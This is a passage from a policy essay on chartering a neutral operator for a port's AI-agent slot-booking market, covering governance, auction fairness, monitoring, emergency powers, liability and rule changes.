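Brookings cites two international bodies as models. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them may be blacklisted, which makes banks wary of it. The Basel Committee sets capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforce. Both bodies depend on someone with the power to exclude or penalise those who break the rules. That power matters for agents because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns, providers may not agree on common standards or follow them. Payment networks and marketplaces could refuse agents that break the standards, but many of these companies sell agent services themselves, so a public authority would need to check that they treated rivals'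 agents fairly.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, consider the markets where agents would trade. They expect such markets to grow by accident, with few barriers to stop a crash among agents from spreading to the rest of the economy. They propose designing the markets deliberately instead, starting with small supervised trials, such as one with a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. The port would suit this approach well. They don't say in their five main recommendations what kind of body should run the markets afterwards.

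They also suggest giving each user the same budget in a special currency to spend on shared resources, so that rich users don't win every auction. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

At the port, this would reverse the result of the ordinary auction, in which the large firms win 80 slots. Suppose each haulier gets 100 tokens for the eight o'clock hour, and the price settles at about 14 tokens a slot. Each small firm buys the two slots it needs and has 71 tokens left, while each large firm spends all its tokens on seven slots. The large firms get 28 slots in all, the same number as if the firms had taken turns.

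But if the operator gave out tokens per truck, the large firms would get about 53 slots, the same as under the proportional rule. So even with the special currency, the operator has to decide whether fairness means treating firms or trucks as equals. It also has to stop large firms from splitting into subsidiaries to collect more tokens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking that each account belongs to a different human, but this would not help when the users are companies.

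Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that separate bodies write the rules for agents, carry out the work and judge disputes. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token would run the system, so the technical part of the proposal deserves some caution. Separating these roles is sensible and doesn't require a blockchain. The port could achieve much of it by having its board write the rules, its staff apply them and an arbitrator hear appeals.

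### Charter terms that keep the operator neutral

The charter's most important term bars the operator, its owners and its staff from having a stake in agents that use the system. The operator should still be allowed to use software, including agents, for testing and monitoring. A user-owned company could not accept the full ban, because its owners' agents use the system. It would instead need managers with no stake in any haulier, and a rule that owners never see one another's data.

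The main objection to the ban is that it excludes the companies with the most experience and the lowest costs. The port could partly address this by renting machines from a cloud company while its own staff control the booking software, the encryption keys and the logs.

The charter also has to say who nominates the board. Nav Canada, the non-profit that runs Canada's air traffic control, has a useful compromise. Airlines choose four of its 15 directors, the government three, unions two and business aviation one. Those ten choose four independent directors, and the 14 then appoint a chief executive, who takes the last seat. The port could let large hauliers, small hauliers, terminals and the port authority choose directors in the same way, so long as no group had a majority and no director worked for a participant. Such directors may know less about haulage than the managers they supervise,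 so an advisory committee of hauliers would help, even without a vote.

An outside monitor needs funding that the operator cannot withhold. A fixed charge of $2 a slot would raise $500,000 a year at the port, and the board should have to get the arbitrator's consent before reducing the charge or dismissing the monitor. Hauliers could reasonably object that the monitor would see every firm's bids and bookings.

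Tomašev and colleagues describe a partial remedy called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. But a monitor that suspects collusion needs to see the actual bids, so the charter should also limit who may read the records and how long the monitor keeps them, and forbid the monitor from sharing them except under a published procedure.

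### Charter terms for emergencies and damage

The operator's emergency powers should be broad but short-lived. The charter could let the operator suspend an agent immediately, but require the operator to give reasons within an hour and the arbitrator to review the decision within three days. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI systems monitor the market and flag problems, other automated systems place temporary holds, and people judge the difficult cases. This process would be fast enough to keep up with agents, but an automated overseer might miss a fault if it runs on the same underlying model as the agents it monitors.

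Before agents resume, somebody should check that the problem is under control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes this step among ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the port could make a similar check compulsory. Even with a quick review, a haulier that the operator suspends by mistake may lose a customer before it gets a hearing, so the charter has to specify who compensates it.

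Liability is hard to assign when several companies' agents cause damage together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. This could help a victim who can't tell which agent was at fault. But the group would have no money of its own, and the 12 hauliers with the faulty update had only bought the same software and never agreed to act together.

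Dividing liability in the contracts would be simpler. Each haulier would be liable for its own agent's bookings, the vendor for its updates, and the operator for breaking its own rules. Vendors will want a low limit on their liability. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. The port could refuse to admit a vendor's agent unless the vendor carried enough insurance to cover the cost of a lost day. This requirement would raise costs for small vendors and might leave the port dependent on two or three large ones.

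If the operator is a non-profit, its liability needs a limit. It has no shareholders to absorb a loss, so its users would pay for the damages through higher charges, as PJM's members did when GreenHat defaulted.

### Charter terms for change

The board should be able to propose any rule, including changes to the voting system, without the users' permission. If a quarter of the users objected, they could propose their own version, and the regulator or arbitrator would choose between the two. New England's grid operator has a similar arrangement. Because the process could take months and an agent can exploit a bad rule within hours, the charter could let the board impose a temporary rule for up to 90 days while the dispute continued.

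PJM's record is a reason to be careful about giving an operator new duties. The port's operator might start by booking slots, then take on safety tests for agents, and later set fees meant to reduce pollution. Each duty might be reasonable, but hauliers who agreed to let it schedule slots never agreed to let it make environmental policy. The charter should list the operator's duties, and adding one should require a separate decision and a review of who has votes and board seats. A strict list could prevent the operator from dealing with a new kind of attack, so temporary emergency measures should be exempt.

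The founders also have to plan for being wrong about the technology. If the charter names a particular protocol or gives one supplier a long contract, the port could be stuck with a poor system when better ones appear. It would be safer to limit the contract to perhaps five years and require the supplier to hand over the registry and logs in a format a competitor can use. Suppliers will charge more for a short contract because they have less time to recover their costs. For a system that costs $3 million a year, even a 10% premium would add only $1.20 to the price of a slot.
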